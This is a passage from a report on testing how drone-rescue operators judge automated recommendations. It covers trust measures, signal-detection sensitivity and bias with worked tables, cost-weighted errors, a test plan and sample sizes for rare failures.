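Measuring trust without asking operators to rate it would avoid interrupting them. In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking data from 22 of the participants in the 2023 experiment. They trained software to distinguish low CONS ratings from high ones based on where a person had looked in the previous 30 seconds. Their best model was right 76 per cent of the time, and they conclude that the approach is viable.

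The other results undermine this. The model identified every low rating, and 76 per cent of the ratings it classed as low were low. Those figures can match the overall accuracy only if the model classed practically every rating as low. A tester with no eye tracker who always answered "low trust" would have done just as well. A version meant to work across people performed poorly, so the models also needed data from each person. People's gaze tended to be more scattered before low ratings, so it may reflect trust to some extent. But an operator may also look around more because she has several drones to attend to.

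Heart rate has not worked any better. In the F-16 experiment, the simulator's metal shell disrupted the wireless signal from the wrist sensors, and only the pilots' heart-rate data were usable. Their heart rates differed significantly around the messages about whether a decision had been right. But the average difference was 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, where readings had a standard deviation of about 0.28, so it was far too small to show what one pilot was thinking. Learning that they had attacked a decoy could also change pilots' heart rates for reasons other than trust. The OFFSET workload estimates had a similar weakness, since stress could inflate them.

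A computed estimate starts from what the drones have done. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors and report changes in their trust. In simplified form, the researchers' model is:

Next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + a constant

Recent performance is how far the swarm's current rate of finding survivors is above or below its long-term rate. A, B and the constant can differ between good and bad spells, because some people lose trust faster than they gain it. About a third of participants did this, 8 per cent gained trust faster than they lost it, and the rest were in between.

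A single model for everyone had larger worst-case errors than models for these three groups or for individuals. For the two smaller groups, the group models had smaller worst-case errors than the individual models, which had fitted the quirks of a single session too closely. The smallest group had only about four people, so this result needs to be replicated. The approach could reduce the number of ratings an operator has to give, but the model's only information about the swarm is which survivors the drones have found, so predicted trust will not fall as it should when a drone flies over someone without detecting them.

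### Separating discrimination from bias

A tester who knows which recommendations are right can measure the operator's judgement directly. *Sensitivity* (d′) is how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones. *Bias* (c) is her general tendency to accept or reject them. If H is the proportion of right recommendations that she accepts, and F is the proportion of wrong ones that she accepts, then:

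d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal distribution, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.64. A d′ of zero means she accepts right and wrong recommendations equally often. A negative c means she leans towards accepting recommendations, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

Suppose a rescue service tests two displays with 200 recommendations each, of which 160 are right. With the old display, operators accept 152 of the right ones and 24 of the 40 wrong ones. H is 152/160 = 0.95 and F is 24/40 = 0.60, so d′ is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 and c is −½ × (1.64 + 0.25) = −0.95.

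| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (hits) | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (correct rejections) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| Bias, c | −0.95 | −0.38 |
| Correct choices | 168 of 200 (84%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

The last row assumes that operators always choose the right alternative when they reject a wrong recommendation. The automation alone would score 80 per cent. With the new display, overall accuracy rises by only two percentage points, but operators accept half as many wrong recommendations and reject twice as many right ones. They seem to be better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and they are less inclined to agree with the automation.

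Even 200 trials per display are too few to be sure that discrimination improved. If the trials are independent, the gain of 0.41 in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.7. The fall in wrong acceptances is too large to attribute to chance, but greater caution alone could explain most of it. The service would need about 1,200 trials per display for an 80 per cent chance of confirming a gain of this size.

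Small tests can also make d′ unreliable. If an operator sees four wrong recommendations and rejects them all, F is zero and d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of recommendations accepted and 1 to the number of trials. F then becomes 0.5/5, or 10 per cent. If she had accepted one of the four, F would be 1.5/5, or 30 per cent, and d′ would be 0.76 lower.

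For comparison, Berger and colleagues report acceptance rates of 34 per cent for right advice and 20 per cent for wrong advice, which give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. These figures are pooled and cover only disagreements, so the rescue service's numbers should be better. Neither d′ nor c changed consistently in the data sets where the AI explained its answers, similar to the mixed results of the advice experiments described earlier.

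### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, although accepting a wrong plan near people can do far more harm than needlessly rejecting a good one. The following table gives the total harm from the mistakes in the example, counting each mistake of the less harmful kind as 1.

| | Equal costs | A wrong acceptance costs 10 | A wrong rejection costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
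| Old display | 32 | 248 | 104 |
| New display | 28 | 136 | 172 |
| Accepting everything | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| Rejecting everything | 160 | 160 | 1,600 |

If a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the new display reduces the total harm by 45 per cent. The old display is then worse than rejecting every recommendation, although its operators made the right choice 84 per cent of the time. If a wrong rejection is the much more harmful mistake, the old display is better than the new one, but accepting every recommendation is better still. Guo and colleagues set the standard that a person and software together should do better than either alone, so the service should also test operators without the planner.

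The costs also determine how cautious an operator should be. She should accept a recommendation only if the evidence favours it by at least this ratio:

(wrong recommendations ÷ right recommendations) × (cost of a wrong acceptance ÷ cost of a wrong rejection) = (40 ÷ 160) × 10 = 2.5

In the standard model, the best bias is the natural logarithm of this ratio divided by d′, which for the new display is 0.92/1.81 = 0.51. The operators' actual bias was −0.38, so they accepted recommendations too readily. With a bias of 0.51 and the same d′, the cost would fall from 136 to about 87. With the old display and its own best bias, it would be about 113. In theory, teaching operators to be more cautious could therefore reduce the cost more than the new display does. But they would have to reject about half of the right recommendations with the old display, or about a third with the new one, and a busy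 operator may not have time to find that many alternatives.

If operators still can't tell good advice from bad, the service may have to change how they use the advice. Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. A colleague could settle disagreements about pictures this way, but wouldn't have time to when a descent has to stop within seconds.

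### A test plan

The participants should have the same training and similar backgrounds to the people who will do the job, and some should take the test at the end of a shift. Wilson and colleagues tested their operators in the evening, mostly after more than 12 hours on duty. The most tired operators responded most strongly to the difference between the two aids. This is only a hint that results from fresh operators may not apply to tired ones, because the study divided just 22 people by both aid and tiredness.

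Each operator should then face conditions like these, in varying order.

| Condition | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Rare, unannounced failure | After an hour of good plans, one would send a drone into a closed area | Whether she rejects it in time |
| One faulty drone among good ones | Drone 5's detector misses people, and the other five work properly | How often she checks drone 5 and each of the others |
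| Peak load | Two pictures, a battery warning and a new plan arrive within a minute | d′, c and the requests she never reached |
| Lost link | A drone loses contact and follows its last instruction | Whether she mistakes its expected position for a real one |
| Long quiet period | Nothing happens for 40 minutes, then a drone slowly drifts without an alert | How long she takes to notice |
| Alarm errors | Some sessions have false alarms, others have faults without an alarm | Her response to the next real alarm, and how often she looks without one |

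Operators' reliance on the fleet needs a separate score for periods of peak load. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) cites research by Hermanns and Teubner which found that people under time pressure are worse at telling correct AI output from faulty output, particularly in complex tasks. An average over the whole session could hide this effect, because most recommendations will arrive when the operator has time to think.

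In the faulty-drone condition, the operator should check drone 5 more often once she has had a chance to discover the fault. If she checks all six more often, her distrust has spread to the other five. Experienced operators should be tested too, because the fighter-pilot study was too small to rule out this effect.

The company should write down what counts as success before anyone takes the test. For the new display in the example, a salesperson could report that wrong acceptances halved, and a critic could report that wrong rejections doubled. Both would be correct. Agreeing on the costs beforehand prevents either of them from choosing the figure that suits them. The criteria for a search fleet might be:

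- Operators accept no more than 10 per cent of dangerous plans, including under peak load.
- They accept at least 85 per cent of sound plans.
- The total cost of their mistakes is lower than with the planner alone or the operators alone.
- At least 95 per cent of operators notice a silent drift before the drone reaches people.

These measures leave out trust questionnaires and ratings, which are more useful afterwards, when they may help explain a failure. An operator who accepted a bad plan despite reporting low trust may have been short of time, while one who reported high trust may have misunderstood what the planner can do.

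### How many trials a rare failure needs

If 20 operators each face one dangerous plan and all reject it, their true miss rate could still be one in ten. Operators with that miss rate would produce the same result 12 per cent of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. It is about 15 per cent after 20 trials without a failure, 5 per cent after 60, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

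Only a dangerous plan or a fault tests whether the operator will notice it, so hours of uneventful flying do not add to the sample size. If a fleet loses a link once every 100 hours, collecting 300 cases would take 30,000 hours. Testers therefore have to create failures in a simulator, but operators who see one every ten minutes will start looking for them. A given fault can surprise each person only once or twice, so 300 surprise trials may require almost 300 people.

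Repeating the trial with the same few people only partly substitutes for testing more people. If one operator in ten habitually misses a certain fault, there is a 35 per cent chance that a group of ten will include no such operator. That group could pass 300 trials without a failure, and the company would still have a serious problem when it hired more staff.

A practical plan uses repeated trials to measure d′ and c, and tests surprise faults on as many different people as the company can recruit. If 60 people are tested and none misses the fault, the company can claim that operators miss it less than about 5 per cent of the time. If a miss could kill someone and 5 per cent is too high, more testing of this kind is unlikely to show that operators are reliable enough. The designer should make the drone prevent the accident by itself, and test that protection in thousands of simulated flights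 that need no operator.
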